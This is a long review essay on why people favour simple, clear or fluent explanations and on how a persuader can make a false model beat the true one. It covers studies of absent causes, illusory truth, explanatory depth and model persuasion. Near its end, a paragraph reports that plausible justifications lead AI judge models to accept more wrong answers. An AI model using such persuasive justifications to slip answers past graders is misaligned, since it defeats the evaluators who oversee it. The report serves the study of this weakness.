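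In the first study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo stated which faults were absent, so participants compared misplaced spring-plugs "(not worn gears or a winding malfunction)" with the opposite combination. This made the atheist reading the correct one, so participants who preferred the plugs when faults were rare should have preferred the other explanation equally strongly when faults were common. On a scale from –5 to 5, participants favoured the plugs by 1.8 points when faults were rare and still by 1.1 points when faults were common. Of the 96 people who judged the clocks after learning of the problems and whose answers could be classified, 41 preferred the single fault in both cases and only 13 switched as they should have.

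The atheist reading also makes the bias in Lombrozo's earlier result look larger. In the group where two diseases were ten times likelier than one, Lombrozo counted aliens with all three diseases as cases of both explanations, partly to avoid exaggerating the effect of simplicity. If each explanation instead rules out the other, the odds against the single disease are about 290 to 1.

### Making the absent causes visible

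If people overlook absent causes, drawing attention to them should reduce the error. In the second study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo described three machines that sometimes need oil. In one version, Machine A takes both mineral and synthetic oil, Machine B takes mineral and Machine C takes synthetic, and both kinds are missing from the store-room. If someone refilled A, both oils would be missing whether or not they also refilled B and C. In the other version, A takes four ounces, B and C take two each, and exactly four ounces are missing. If someone refilled A, they cannot have refilled B or C.

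When refills were common, the second version weakened the preference for the single machine by about one point on the scale but did not reverse it. The share of participants who switched correctly between the rare and common cases rose from 16% to 34%.

The third study worked better. In one version the machines were on or off, and in the other they were in high-power or low-power mode. Both modes used some electricity, so "not in high-power mode" became a state with its own effect. With the two modes, participants favoured A by 2.2 points when high power was rare and B and C by 1.9 points when it was common, which is close to the full reversal that the arithmetic requires. With machines that were on or off, the corresponding figures were 2.5 and 0.9.

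This supports the idea that neglecting absences causes part of the bias, but it does not isolate that effect. Once every machine is in some mode, both explanations describe three active machines, so neither is simpler. The change may therefore have worked partly by removing the difference in simplicity. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo recognise this possibility, noting that people might still prefer simpler explanations because they are easier to process.

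Ignoring absent causes is usually a reasonable shortcut. Someone explaining that Alice fetched a glass of water because she was thirsty wouldn't add that she was not watering plants or putting out a fire. Nobody could list every absent cause, and when the possible causes are rare, the shortcut still leads to the right explanation. It fails when the other causes are common and the explanation excludes them, as often happens when experts disagree. An expert who blames only the bearing is also claiming that the steel was good and that there were enough operators, and a listener who ignores absent causes will miss both claims.

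### When causes are uncertain or social

Lombrozo's alien diseases always produce their symptoms, so the competing explanations fit the evidence equally well. In most real cases, a cause only sometimes produces its effect. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) suggest in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* that people then use two opposing rules of thumb, treating a simple explanation as more probable before considering the evidence and a complex one as a better fit to the evidence.

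They tested this by asking about the prior and the fit separately. One group judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have one particular disease or two others, and favoured the single disease by 2.2 points on a scale from –5 to 5. A different group judged whether an elf with the single disease or an elf with the two others was more likely to develop both symptoms, and favoured the elf with two diseases by 1.4 points.

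If both rules are at work, uncertainty about whether causes produce their effects should weaken the preference for simplicity. Johnson and colleagues found that it did. When diseases always caused their symptoms, people favoured the single disease by 3.8 points. In another condition, each of the two diseases caused its own symptom 70% of the time and the single disease caused both symptoms 50% of the time, so the two explanations fit the symptoms almost equally well. The preference fell clearly, to 2.5 points, but remained strong.

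The subject matter had a similar effect. For physical systems, such as abnormal ultraviolet waves, people thought a single cause more probable beforehand and saw no difference in fit. For social systems, such as a volleyball team's good teamwork, they thought one cause and two equally probable beforehand, but that two fitted better. Together, these judgements should produce a preference for two causes in social cases. But when Johnson and colleagues asked another group directly for the most likely explanation, people preferred the single cause in every domain. The preference ranged from 2.8 points for physical systems with certain effects to 1.2 points for social systems with uncertain ones. Johnson and colleagues suggest that stating exact probabilities in this last study may have made people less inclined to treat complexity as a sign of good fit.

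The claim about fit is the less secure half of the theory. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) found the opposite, with an average fit of 81% for the single disease and 66% for the pair. They then reproduced both results and traced the difference partly to wording, which changed people's assumptions about how often symptoms occur together when caused by one disease or by two.

### When people want more detail

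For everyday events, however, Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) argue in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event. In one example, participants read either one or three pieces of good news about a university that was having a great year. Those who read three expected a satisfying explanation to be more complex (5.6 on a nine-point scale, against 5.0 for those who read one). Mixing good and bad news also raised the expected complexity, even though the number of details stayed the same.

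Lim and Oppenheimer then showed 523 people explanations that earlier participants had written. Satisfaction rose with the complexity of the explanation for both kinds of event, by 0.52 points per step for complex events and 0.24 for simple ones. This only partly supports matching, because people preferred more complex explanations even for simple events.

In Lim and Oppenheimer's study, the explanations that raters judged more complex described one or two causes at greater length rather than naming more causes. The researchers asked people how satisfying an explanation was, so a high rating need not mean that people thought it more likely to be true.

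They also describe an experiment in which Zemla and colleagues (2017) asked why China's population had not fallen after 35 years of the one-child policy. One answer was that ethnic minorities and rural people were exempt, and another was that people were living longer and wealthier couples could pay the fines. Participants preferred an answer that combined all these reasons. By the conjunction rule, the combined answer cannot be more probable than any of its parts. But exemptions, paid fines and longer lives can all raise a population at the same time, so naming only one leaves out part of the answer. In the alien cases, one disease was enough, so adding another explained nothing more.

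That difference probably strongly affects which way the preference goes. People tend to prefer one cause when they choose between rival causes that would each be sufficient, especially when the causes are certain to produce their effects and the system is physical. They tend to prefer more causes, or more detail, when the causes add up and they are judging how satisfying the explanation is. Uncertain effects and social subjects weakened the preference for one cause without reversing it. In the alien and machine tasks, stating the combined probability or turning absences into visible causes did reverse it. An expert who blames a cracked bridge on one bad weld will therefore probably gain more from this bias than one who blames inflation on a single policy.

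### Judging flexibility instead of counting causes

All these experiments measure simplicity by the number of causes or the amount of detail, but the statistical case for simplicity concerns flexibility. In *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 202 people to see whether people penalise flexible models as Bayes' rule does. Each participant saw ten scattered dots and two shapes, and had to say which shape contained the point the dots were scattered around. The instructions compared the dots to seeds from a flower growing in one of two flower beds.

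Suppose one candidate explanation is a single point, the other is a line, and the data lie halfway between them. Someone who looks only at the nearest part of each shape will judge them equally good. Bayes' rule favours the point because it averages the fit over the whole line, as it did over the possible biases of the coin.

Piasini and colleagues separated the penalty into four parts and measured how strongly people responded to each, relative to their response to distance. A score of 1 is the ideal response and 0 is no response. The score was 4.7 for the number of dimensions, 1.1 for whether the best-fitting point lay on the edge of a shape, 0.2 for the shape's volume (roughly, how many distinguishable sources it contains) and 2.2 for its curvature near the best-fitting point. On average, people's penalties were in the right direction for all four parts, but they were nearly five times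 too large for dimensions and far too small for volume.

Participants are unlikely to have learned this during the experiment, because they received feedback only after every 100 trials, and an ideal observer who applied the penalties would have been right only about 1% more often than one who ignored them. Piasini and colleagues also found that people kept preferring simpler shapes in conditions where doing so hurt their performance.

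People do not always penalise flexibility. Johnson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment (Johnson, Jin and Keil, 2014) in which laypeople chose curves for scatterplots. They tended to choose curves more complex than the data justified, and they believed that the more complex curves lay closer to the points even when the fit was the same. This task differs from the flower-bed task in many ways, so it is hard to say why the results differ. Perhaps a bending line draws attention to the points it passes near, while the flower-bed task makes people think about where the data came from. An expert who shows the factory manager a curve that follows every rise and fall in output may be relying on the opposite error from the one that favours the worn-bearing explanation.

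## How does a clear presentation raise belief?

The experiments with aliens and antique clocks varied the explanation itself. An expert can also keep the same model and change only its presentation, with a cleaner slide, a second mention in the summary or a brain scan beside the text. These changes don't affect the model's prior or its fit, so they should not change the posterior unless good presentation is evidence of good work. Some kinds of presentation do raise belief, but several famous effects shrank or disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments.

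### Easy to read

*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* gives the standard account of how fluency, or ease of processing, turns into belief. Coherent arguments are easier to follow, so ease carries some information about quality. But a claim can also be easy to process because the reader has met it before or because the print stands out from the page. People notice the feeling of ease more readily than its source, so they attribute ease caused by the print to the claim itself and find the claim more believable.

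Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, tested this with 229 undergraduates and 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". Some statements appeared on a white screen in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often, although the colour had nothing to do with where the city was. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations (a measure of how widely judgements are spread).

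The effect may be smaller still. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies that also varied colour contrast. People read the high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer. After combining their results with the published studies, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought. A legible typeface will probably do little to make an expert's model more believable.

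Legibility may have more influence on what readers think of the thing described. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* describes an experiment in which Song and Schwarz gave people the same exercise instructions in either plain Arial or a brush-style font. Those who read the Arial version expected the exercise to take less time. A tidy diagram of the press might similarly make the fault look easier to repair, but the participants in that experiment weren't judging whether a claim was true.

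### Hearing it again

The evidence for repetition is much stronger. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes a study in which Hasher and colleagues asked people to rate how valid true and false statements seemed, three times, two weeks apart. Some of the later statements were repeats and others were new. People rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether or not they were true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

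Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies with weak or negative results seemed to be missing from the literature, and after correcting for this the team estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement will be rated truer than a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Many studies left out statistics needed for the calculation, and different ways of filling them in gave estimates from 0.35 to 0.44, so the conclusion changes little.

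The effect varied with what people were doing when they first met a statement.

| Condition at first exposure | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Passive reading or listening | 0.47 |
| An unrelated task | 0.42 |
| Judging whether the statement is true | 0.10 |
| A cue that the statement is false | –0.18 |

The last figure is negative because people who had learned that the repeated statements were false rated them as less true than new ones. Simple labels such as "disputed" did not reliably have this effect. Corrective feedback and information about an unreliable source did, although only a few studies tested each. A general warning that some statements might be false made no clear difference. Judging whether a statement is true when first encountering it may protect people only briefly, since Ye and colleagues cite studies in which the protection faded after about two days.

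The effect was weaker for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary statements (0.41). Ye and colleagues suggest this is because researchers often chose trivia statements that people could not judge as true or false, but did not choose headlines that way. Most claims in an expert report are more like the trivia. A manager who knows nothing about bearings has little besides familiarity to go on when judging a sentence that appears in the summary, the main text and the closing slide.

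Repeating a claim more often raises belief further, with diminishing returns. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. Ratings of truth kept rising, but the second exposure produced the largest gain. Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024), in *The illusory certainty*, found that repetition also makes people surer of their judgements, regardless of the facts. This leads directly to overprecision, because listeners become more certain without receiving any new evidence.

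Most psychologists explain the effect by fluency, but a rival account is the referential theory, in which a statement seems true when the concepts it mentions are already linked coherently in memory, and repetition strengthens those links. The two theories can both be right. Three experiments in *Reversing the Truth Effect* support the idea that people learn to treat fluency as a sign of truth because the two usually go together. After a training phase in which easy-to-process statements were mostly false, people judged repeated statements to be less true.

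### Feeling able to judge

A clear text can also change how much readers think they need an expert. Scharrer and colleagues (2017) called this the easiness effect. Fradera (2017) reports in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* that the researchers gave 73 German adults four scenarios in which a friend with a health problem asked about a claim, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. After each scenario, participants read a real article about relevant research. Two articles came from sources for medical professionals and two from the popular press, but the researchers hid where each was published.

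Readers found both kinds of article credible, and both increased their belief in the claim. They agreed with it more strongly after the popular articles than after the other kind, felt surer that they understood the issue and were less inclined to consult an expert. Simplified articles may give readers the impression of "a fairly complete picture of the issue at hand", according to the paper, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*.

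Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* criticised the experiment's size, but a more relevant weakness here is that the experiment used real articles, which differed in technical detail as well as in ease. Readers of the popular articles may have felt surer because the text was easy, or because it left out details that would have made them hesitate. In related experiments, telling readers that a topic was complex and controversial weakened the effect without removing it, which suggests that missing caveats explain only part of the effect.

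Either way, a manager given an easy-to-read account of the bearing fault may believe it more and, for the same reason, see less need to ask a second engineer. Cost may be one reason people skip a second opinion, but feeling that they already understand the problem also makes a second opinion seem pointless.

### Explaining it back

That feeling is easy to test, and it often turns out to be wrong. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets, cylinder locks and helicopters. The participants then explained in writing, step by step, how some of the devices worked, and rated their earlier understanding again. Next they answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, such as how to pick the lock, and gave another rating. Finally they read an expert's explanation.

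People rated their own understanding lower after they tried to write the explanation. Rozenblit and Keil named the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. People's ratings of their current understanding rose again after they read the expert's account, so the exercise had not simply made them more modest about everything. The first study had only sixteen graduate students, but Rozenblit and Keil found the same pattern in undergraduates, including students at a less selective university.

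The illusion is stronger for mechanisms than for other kinds of knowledge. People were much better at judging whether they knew a country's capital, the plot of a film or the steps in a recipe. Someone who tries to name a capital finds out at once whether they can. An explanation has no such clear end point, because each step has a further mechanism beneath it, so a person can stop at "the teeth interlock" and feel finished. The illusion was also larger for devices with many visible parts. Rozenblit and Keil thought that people mistake what they could work out with the object in front of them for what they already know.

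An expert's diagram makes the parts of an explanation visible. While the whiteboard is in view, the manager can follow the arrows from the worn bearing to the lost output and may mistake this for understanding the fault. Asking the manager to wipe the board and explain why a worn bearing would reduce output by this much, rather than half as much, would show how much of that understanding depended on the diagram.

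Trying to explain how something works lowers people's confidence that they understand it, but it may not change what they believe. Fernbach and colleagues (2013) asked Americans to explain step by step how political policies would work, such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Afterward, people rated their understanding lower and took less extreme positions. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the experiments with about a thousand participants, whose ratings of their understanding also fell but whose positions did not become more moderate. If this holds for expert advice, a manager could discover that they cannot explain the bearing model and still believe it.

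It is sometimes reasonable for people to trust something they cannot explain. Most people cannot explain how a vaccine works, but they are right to trust it because of the trials. Being unable to explain it undermines only the confidence that came from thinking they understood how it works.

### Brain scans, equations and graphs

Some presentations add material that looks scientific but does not support the claim. The best-known cases come from neuroscience. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by either a good explanation or a circular one that restated the finding. Some explanations also mentioned brain regions, which added nothing to the logic. On a scale from –3 to 3, people without training rated the circular explanations –0.73 on average without the neuroscience and 0.16 with it. Ratings of good explanations barely rose. The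 irrelevant wording also swayed students taking a neuroscience course, but not experts.

Later experiments have largely supported this result. Schoenherr and Thomson (2021), in *Persuasive Features of Scientific Explanations*, note that Rhodes and colleagues (2014) replicated it after controlling for what readers already believed about the topic. Hopkins and colleagues (2016) found that people also preferred explanations in other sciences when these contained irrelevant details from a more fundamental science. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments by Bennett and McLaughlin (2024) found a modest overall effect of neuroscience material. The effect was larger when people rated their satisfaction or understanding than when they rated how convincing an argument was or reached a verdict as mock jurors. Irrelevant neuroscience therefore seems to affect how well people feel something has been explained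 more than how much they believe it.

Brain images have added very little to how convincing people find an article's reasoning. McCabe and Castel (2008) gave students short articles with doubtful reasoning, one of which argued that watching television helps with maths because both activities use the same part of the brain. Students rated the reasoning higher when the article came with a brain scan than when it came with a bar chart. Michael and colleagues (2013) then ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people, varying the setting, the kind of participant and the reward for taking part. When they pooled their results with the original data, a brain image raised ratings by only 0.07 points on a four-point scale.

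Schoenherr and Thomson also suggest that neuroscience wording may work because it calls up a vivid picture of the brain, in which case we learn more from the experiments about imagery than about science. The failure of actual brain images to persuade counts against that suggestion. However, King-Nyberg (2025), in *The photo-truthiness effect*, describes studies in which people were more likely to judge a claim true when it came with a related photograph, even though the photograph offered no evidence for it. A likely reason for the difference is that a photograph of the subject helps people imagine a short, unfamiliar claim, whereas a brain scan does not help them imagine why television would improve arithmetic.

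The evidence on equations is thin. Eriksson (2012) showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees two research abstracts, one of which had an extra sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper. Readers from the humanities, the social sciences and several other fields tended to rate the research higher when it had the equation, but readers trained in mathematics, science or technology did not. This difference makes sense, since only the second group could see that the equation was meaningless, but it depends on comparing small subgroups within one sample.

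Tal and Wansink (2016) told 61 people about a new drug and showed some of them a simple graph that repeated the numbers in the text. Of those who saw the graph, 97% believed that the drug would reduce illness, compared with 68% of the others. But Dragicevic and Jansen (2018) ran four replications with 623 people and found that the graph made the text no more persuasive, and sometimes less so. The graph did seem to slightly improve people's understanding of the drug's effect, so an expert who adds a chart may simply be explaining better.

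The evidence that irrelevant additions raise belief is strongest for words that read as part of the explanation. An expert who writes that the fall in output "reflects tribological degradation at the bearing interface" has said only that the bearing wore out, but the manager may be left with a stronger sense of knowing why output fell.

### Clarity as a signal to stop

Most of these experiments measure belief immediately after one short text. In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen considers what happens next. Nobody has time to investigate everything fully, so people need a rough way of telling when they have thought enough about a question. Nguyen proposes that one common signal is the feeling of clarity, so that people keep thinking while they are confused and move on to more pressing matters once things feel clear.

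People can feel that they understand something when they don't. The feeling is useful because it lets them stop without the exhaustive investigation they would need to be certain they understood it fully, so it has to be fallible. Anyone who can produce the feeling artificially can therefore end an inquiry before anyone finds the flaws. Nguyen compares this to a Potemkin village, where the builder needs only façades, as long as they persuade visitors not to go indoors.

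Nguyen grants that readers may doubt whether ease alone could stop people from investigating something important. An imitation of the experience of understanding is more likely to stop them. That experience includes the moment when scattered facts fit together, and the power a person then has to sort new cases quickly, produce explanations on demand and pass them on. An honest inquirer can offer both only as far as the facts allow, while someone who does not care about the truth can design a system of ideas to provide as much of both as possible.

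Nguyen's first example is conspiracy theories. They explain almost any event in terms of one hidden struggle and treat critics as part of the plot, so believers can easily explain even contrary evidence. The second example, which needs no bad intentions, is institutions reducing complicated things to numbers, as the United Nations does when it gives each country a single score for human development. Such numbers are easy to compare, average and cite. Nguyen argues that this convenience can make people stop asking whether the number measures what they care about. The same can happen with an expert model that reduces a factory's troubles to one "reliability index".

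Clarity can also make the speaker look more expert, because people who cannot judge the content take the ability to explain as a sign of knowledge. A clear presentation then raises trust in both the model and the person presenting it. Goldman's doubt about smooth replies applies more strongly here, since the listener may not recognize the smoothness as a debating skill.

Nguyen presents the central claim as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. The easiness effect fits the hypothesis, because readers of easy articles felt less need to consult anyone. The illusion of explanatory depth fits too, because people had apparently stopped thinking about zips long before they understood them. But neither experiment shows people ending an inquiry that they would otherwise have continued and that would have exposed a mistake.

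### Does the feeling usually track the truth?

Clarity is normally a good sign. People find a subject easy when they have experience of it, and a muddled explanation often comes from a muddled expert. Nguyen accepts much of this and cites Reber and Unkelbach (2010), who used Bayes' rule to show that fluency is a useful guide to truth when people meet more true statements than false ones.

How well a feeling of clarity indicates that a model is right also depends on who controls the clarity. Suppose 70% of the models a manager hears are right, and a right model feels clear 60% of the time. The table gives the probability that a model that feels clear is right, for different rates at which wrong models feel clear.

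| Wrong models that feel clear | Probability that a clear model is right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 82% |
| 60% | 70% |
| 90% | 61% |

In the first row, clarity is evidence that a model is right, and it raises the probability from 70% to 82%. In the second row, it leaves the probability unchanged. In the last row, where people with wrong models have worked hard on their presentation, clarity lowers the probability, although most clear models are still right. A manager cannot easily tell which row applies. In some fields, such as bridge building, the manager would eventually find out because structures built on a bad theory fail. In fields without such tests, Nguyen points out, people get little feedback that would teach them to stop trusting the feeling of clarity.

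Nguyen proposes treating an explanation that feels too satisfying as a reason to look harder, much as people have learned to be wary of snack foods that taste too good. The table suggests limiting that suspicion to speakers who have both a motive and the skill to make a wrong model appealing. Applying it to everyone would penalise experts who understand the problem and explain it well.

*The dark side of clarity* (Nie, 2024) examines how clear experiences affect people who already have contrary evidence. Nie accepts that clear experiences are usually accurate and give a person some initial justification for believing what seems clear. But Nie argues that they also have a separate causal pull on belief, which can remain after evidence cancels the justification. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Most people believe the ruler because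 the evidence has the stronger pull. Nie suggests that in some delusions and some ordinary stubborn beliefs, the experience is so clear that its pull is stronger than that of the evidence.

Nie also distinguishes clarity from confident assertion. If Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, told a stranger that the theorem was true, the stranger would have an excellent reason to believe it, but that alone would not make the theorem seem clear, as following the proof could. An expert who explains a model therefore influences listeners in a way that one who only vouches for it does not, and they may be slower to give up the belief when the explanation turns out to be wrong. Nie supports this with examples and conceptual argument, not experiments, and leaves open why the sense of clarity persists in some cases and fades in others. Nie's account may explain why a reader who notices the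 two idle times in the bearing report might still believe it.

Plausible explanations have a similar effect on AI models that grade other models' answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 such judges on questions about images. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when they saw the answers alone, but only 29.7% when they also saw an ordinary justification. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect. The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, so the explanations made them more lenient without clearly changing how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

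## How can a false model beat the true one?

An expert can change a listener's mind by offering a different explanation of data they have both already seen. Economists call this model persuasion. For example, an estate agent might tell buyers that houses in a neighbourhood are expensive because of its schools. The buyers already know the prices, but the explanation changes what they conclude from them.

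*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) sets out the theory on which most later work builds. The listener knows the data, has a prior about what they want to predict, and starts with a default model, their own reading of the data. A persuader then offers another model. If it fits the data at least as well as the default, the listener adopts it and applies Bayes' rule as though it were certainly true. The persuader cannot change the data or the listener's prior, but can look at the data before choosing a model.

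### Five startups

In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example, an investor is deciding whether to back an entrepreneur's sixth startup. The first two failed and the next three succeeded. In truth, every startup has the same chance of success. The investor does not know that chance and, before seeing this record, considers every value from 0 to 100% equally likely.

If the chance of success is θ, the probability of two failures followed by three successes is (1 – θ)² × θ³. Averaging this over all values of θ with a uniform prior gives the fit of the true model, which is 1/60, or 1.7%. With the same prior, someone who has seen S successes in K startups should give the next one a (S + 1)/(K + 2) probability of success, which here is 4/7, or 57%.

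The entrepreneur, who wants the money, says that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups matter. This model has two unknown chances of success, one for each period. The probability of two failures, averaged over the possible values of the first, is 1/3, and the probability of three successes, averaged over those of the second, is 1/4. The fit is the product, 1/12 or 8.3%, and the forecast for the sixth startup is 4/5, or 80%.

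The false model fits the data five times better than the true one, so the investor adopts it. The investor has made no arithmetic error and has compared the models by their Bayes factor, as statisticians recommend.

### Correcting for hindsight

The comparison doesn't account for the entrepreneur choosing the date of the change after seeing the results. A listener who had thought in advance that something might change would have had to consider all four possible dates.

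| Model | Fit | Forecast for the sixth startup |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1/60 | 57% |
| Change after startup 1 | 1/40 | 67% |
| Change after startup 2 | 1/12 | 80% |
| Change after startup 3 | 1/36 | 75% |
| Change after startup 4 | 1/60 | 67% |

If the four dates were equally likely beforehand, the fit of "there was one change" is the average of the last four fits, about 1/26. This reduces its advantage over the true model from a factor of 5 to about 2.3. A listener who gives "no change" and "one change" equal priors should then put the probability of a change at 70%. The forecast averaged over the dates is 75% if there was a change, and the forecast is 57% if there was none. Weighting these by their probabilities gives a forecast of about 70%.

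Most of the correction comes from treating the date as an adjustable parameter. Bayes' rule penalises a model for numbers it leaves open, as it did with the coin of unknown bias, but not for numbers that someone has already set to their best-fitting values. The entrepreneur's story sounds more definite than "something changed at some point", which hides the search for the best-fitting date.

The remaining gap between 70% and 57% comes from the priors. If the investor thinks only one entrepreneur in ten goes through such a change, the probability of a change is 20% and the forecast is 61%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's listener has no such priors and jumps to 80%.

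### Fit against movement

A persuader still cannot make the listener believe just anything. Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this with Pat, who thinks that 20% of actively managed funds are good and will invest only if a fund has at least a 50% chance of being good. Last year the fund had high returns. Pat's default model is that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high returns in a given year. The model's fit is 75% × 20% + 25% × 80%, or 35%, and Pat's posterior is 43%, too low to invest.

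Suppose a broker tells Pat that only good funds ever have high returns. Believing this would make Pat certain that the fund is good. But if it were true, high returns would occur only 20% of the time, so the broker's model fits worse than Pat's own, and Pat rejects it as too good to be true. The broker can persuade Pat with a weaker claim, that good funds always have high returns and about 19% of bad ones do. This model's fit is 35%, matching the default, and it gives Pat a 57% posterior that the fund is good, so Pat invests.

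Bayes' rule limits how confident the broker can make Pat that the fund is good. The posterior probability that the fund is good equals the prior, multiplied by the probability of high returns if the fund is good, divided by the model's fit. Since the probability of high returns cannot exceed 1, the posterior cannot exceed the prior divided by the fit. The fit must be at least 35%, so the broker can never get Pat above 20% ÷ 35%, or 57%. If Pat thought that only 10% of funds were good, the default model's fit would be 30% and the limit would be 33%, so no story about last year's returns would persuade Pat to invest.

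Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe a trade-off between fit, which is how likely a model makes the data, and movement, which is how much it changes the listener's beliefs. If a model implies that the data were unsurprising, they give the listener little reason to change their mind. A model under which the data reveal something remarkable also implies that such data are rare, which lowers its fit.

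### Why noisy data help the persuader

A persuader can move a listener's belief further when the listener's default model fits the data badly. Suppose very high returns are also possible, but Pat's default model gives them only a 7% chance. The broker can now say that all good funds, and only good funds, have very high returns. Under that model the chance of very high returns is 20%, so Pat accepts it and becomes certain that the fund is good.

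When outcomes are noisy, a false model can often fit the past better than the true one, because the true model gives low probability to any particular history. Suppose each of an entrepreneur's startups has a 50% chance of success. Five startups can then produce 32 equally likely histories. In 14 of these (44%), some story in which the chance of success changed once both fits better than the truth and raises the forecast for the next startup. If each startup instead has a 95% chance of success, this happens only about 9% of the time.

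More data do not necessarily protect the listener. A longer track record gives the persuader more points at which to claim that something changed, and each new random result lowers the true model's fit. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that, with enough data open to interpretation, a persuader can lead a sufficiently open-minded listener to almost any belief. Data with only one plausible reading constrain the persuader, and enough of them rule out false stories.

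Schwartzstein and Sunderam's best real example is Jim Collins's *Good to Great*, a management book that looked for the common traits of 11 companies with fifteen years of exceptional stock returns. They compared two models of the companies' returns over the thirty years Collins studied. In one, the average return never changed. In the other, it changed once, when Collins says the companies went from good to great. The second model was eight times more probable given the data, but Collins had chosen both the companies and the dates after seeing the returns. Over nearly twenty more years, the companies did slightly worse than the market, and with those years included the second model was 25% less probable than the first. The book was still among the five best-selling business books in 2016–17.

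### When persuaders compete

In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, competition often does not stop a bad model from winning, because persuaders compete on how well their models fit the data, and the true model may fit poorly.

The following forecasts from the startup example assume that the investor will consider any interpretation of the five results, including ones stranger than a single change. A persuader who faces only the true model can push the forecast for the sixth startup to 99%. If the opponent also wants the investor to reach the correct forecast of 57% but is willing to use a false model, the persuader can reach only 76%, because a false model can lead to the same forecast as the true one while fitting the results 29 times better. If one persuader wants the investor to invest and the other doesn't, the forecast returns to 50%, where it stood before the investor saw any results.

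In the last case, whenever one side offers a model that changes the investor's beliefs, the other can offer one that fits the results better and changes those beliefs less. The contest ends with the best-fitting model, in which the results were bound to happen whatever the entrepreneur's ability. Under that model the results are no evidence of ability, so the investor ignores them, even though they slightly favour the entrepreneur.

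Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply the same reasoning to trials. If the prosecution and defence are equally skilled and all the evidence is open to interpretation, the juror reaches the verdict they would have reached from their prior beliefs alone. This result depends on the juror hearing both accounts before settling on either. If the juror has time to absorb the prosecutor's account first, the defence may be unable to change their mind.

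An honest expert who insists on an accurate model is at a disadvantage. A climate scientist who admits that much of the short-term variation in temperature is noise is giving the true model, but that model fits the record poorly because it leaves the noise unexplained. A rival who offers an explanation for every warm and cold year will seem to understand the record better.

### Do people choose the model that fits best?

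Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, tested the central assumption with 300 people online. Each task involved two bags, A and B, of six balls each, and two cartoon robots, each with its own plan for how many purple and orange balls to put in each bag. The computer picked one robot at random to fill the bags, then drew a ball from a randomly chosen bag. Participants saw both plans and the ball's colour but did not know which robot or bag the computer had picked. They then estimated the probability that the ball came from bag A.

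The robots are the models. Participants also saw the correct probability of bag A under each robot's plan, so that errors in choosing between models could be separated from errors in applying them.

In a task that Aina (2025) works through in a presentation, one of two robots has filled bags A and B. The first robot puts six purple balls in A and one in B, and the second puts one in A and two in B. If a ball drawn from one of the bags is purple, the probability that it came from bag A is 6/7, or 86%, if the first robot filled the bags and 1/3, or 33%, if the second did. But the purple ball is also evidence about which robot filled them. The first robot uses seven purple balls and the second only three, so the first is 70% likely to have filled the bags. The correct probability of bag A is therefore 70% × 86% + 30% × 33% = 70%.

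Some people treat the ball as evidence about the bag but forget that it is also evidence about which plan is real, so they give each plan the same weight as before the draw. Aina and Schneider call this one-stage updating, and it gives 60% for the purple ball. Someone who follows only the best-fitting plan answers 86%.

| Rule | Answer after a purple ball | Answer after an orange ball | Share of all answers |
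|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting model only | 86% | 56% | 33% |
| One-stage updating | 60% | 28% | 18% |
| Worst-fitting model only | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Bayes' rule | 70% | 36% | 8% |

The last column counts answers within two percentage points of each rule, across all the tasks. Most participants who relied on a single model seem to have tried to choose the one that fit better but sometimes picked the wrong one, since hardly anybody consistently chose the worse model. The average answer was only about five points from the correct one because different errors partly cancelled, but few participants came close to the correct answer themselves.

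The effect of following the best fit shows up when the same person sees both colours. The probability of bag A starts at 50%. Under Bayes' rule, if one colour raises it, the other must lower it. Someone who always follows the best-fitting plan says 86% after purple, when the first robot's plan fits better, and 56% after orange, when the second's does, so either colour makes them surer of bag A. In half of the 300 pairs of answers, both answers moved in the same direction, and most of those pairs moved in the direction that following the best fit would produce.

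Noise could have caused the flaw in some of these pairs, so in a later study Aina and Schneider used robots whose plans agreed on which bag the evidence favoured and disagreed only about how strongly. The share of pairs with the flaw fell from 55% to 9%, which suggests that conflicting models cause most of the flaw.

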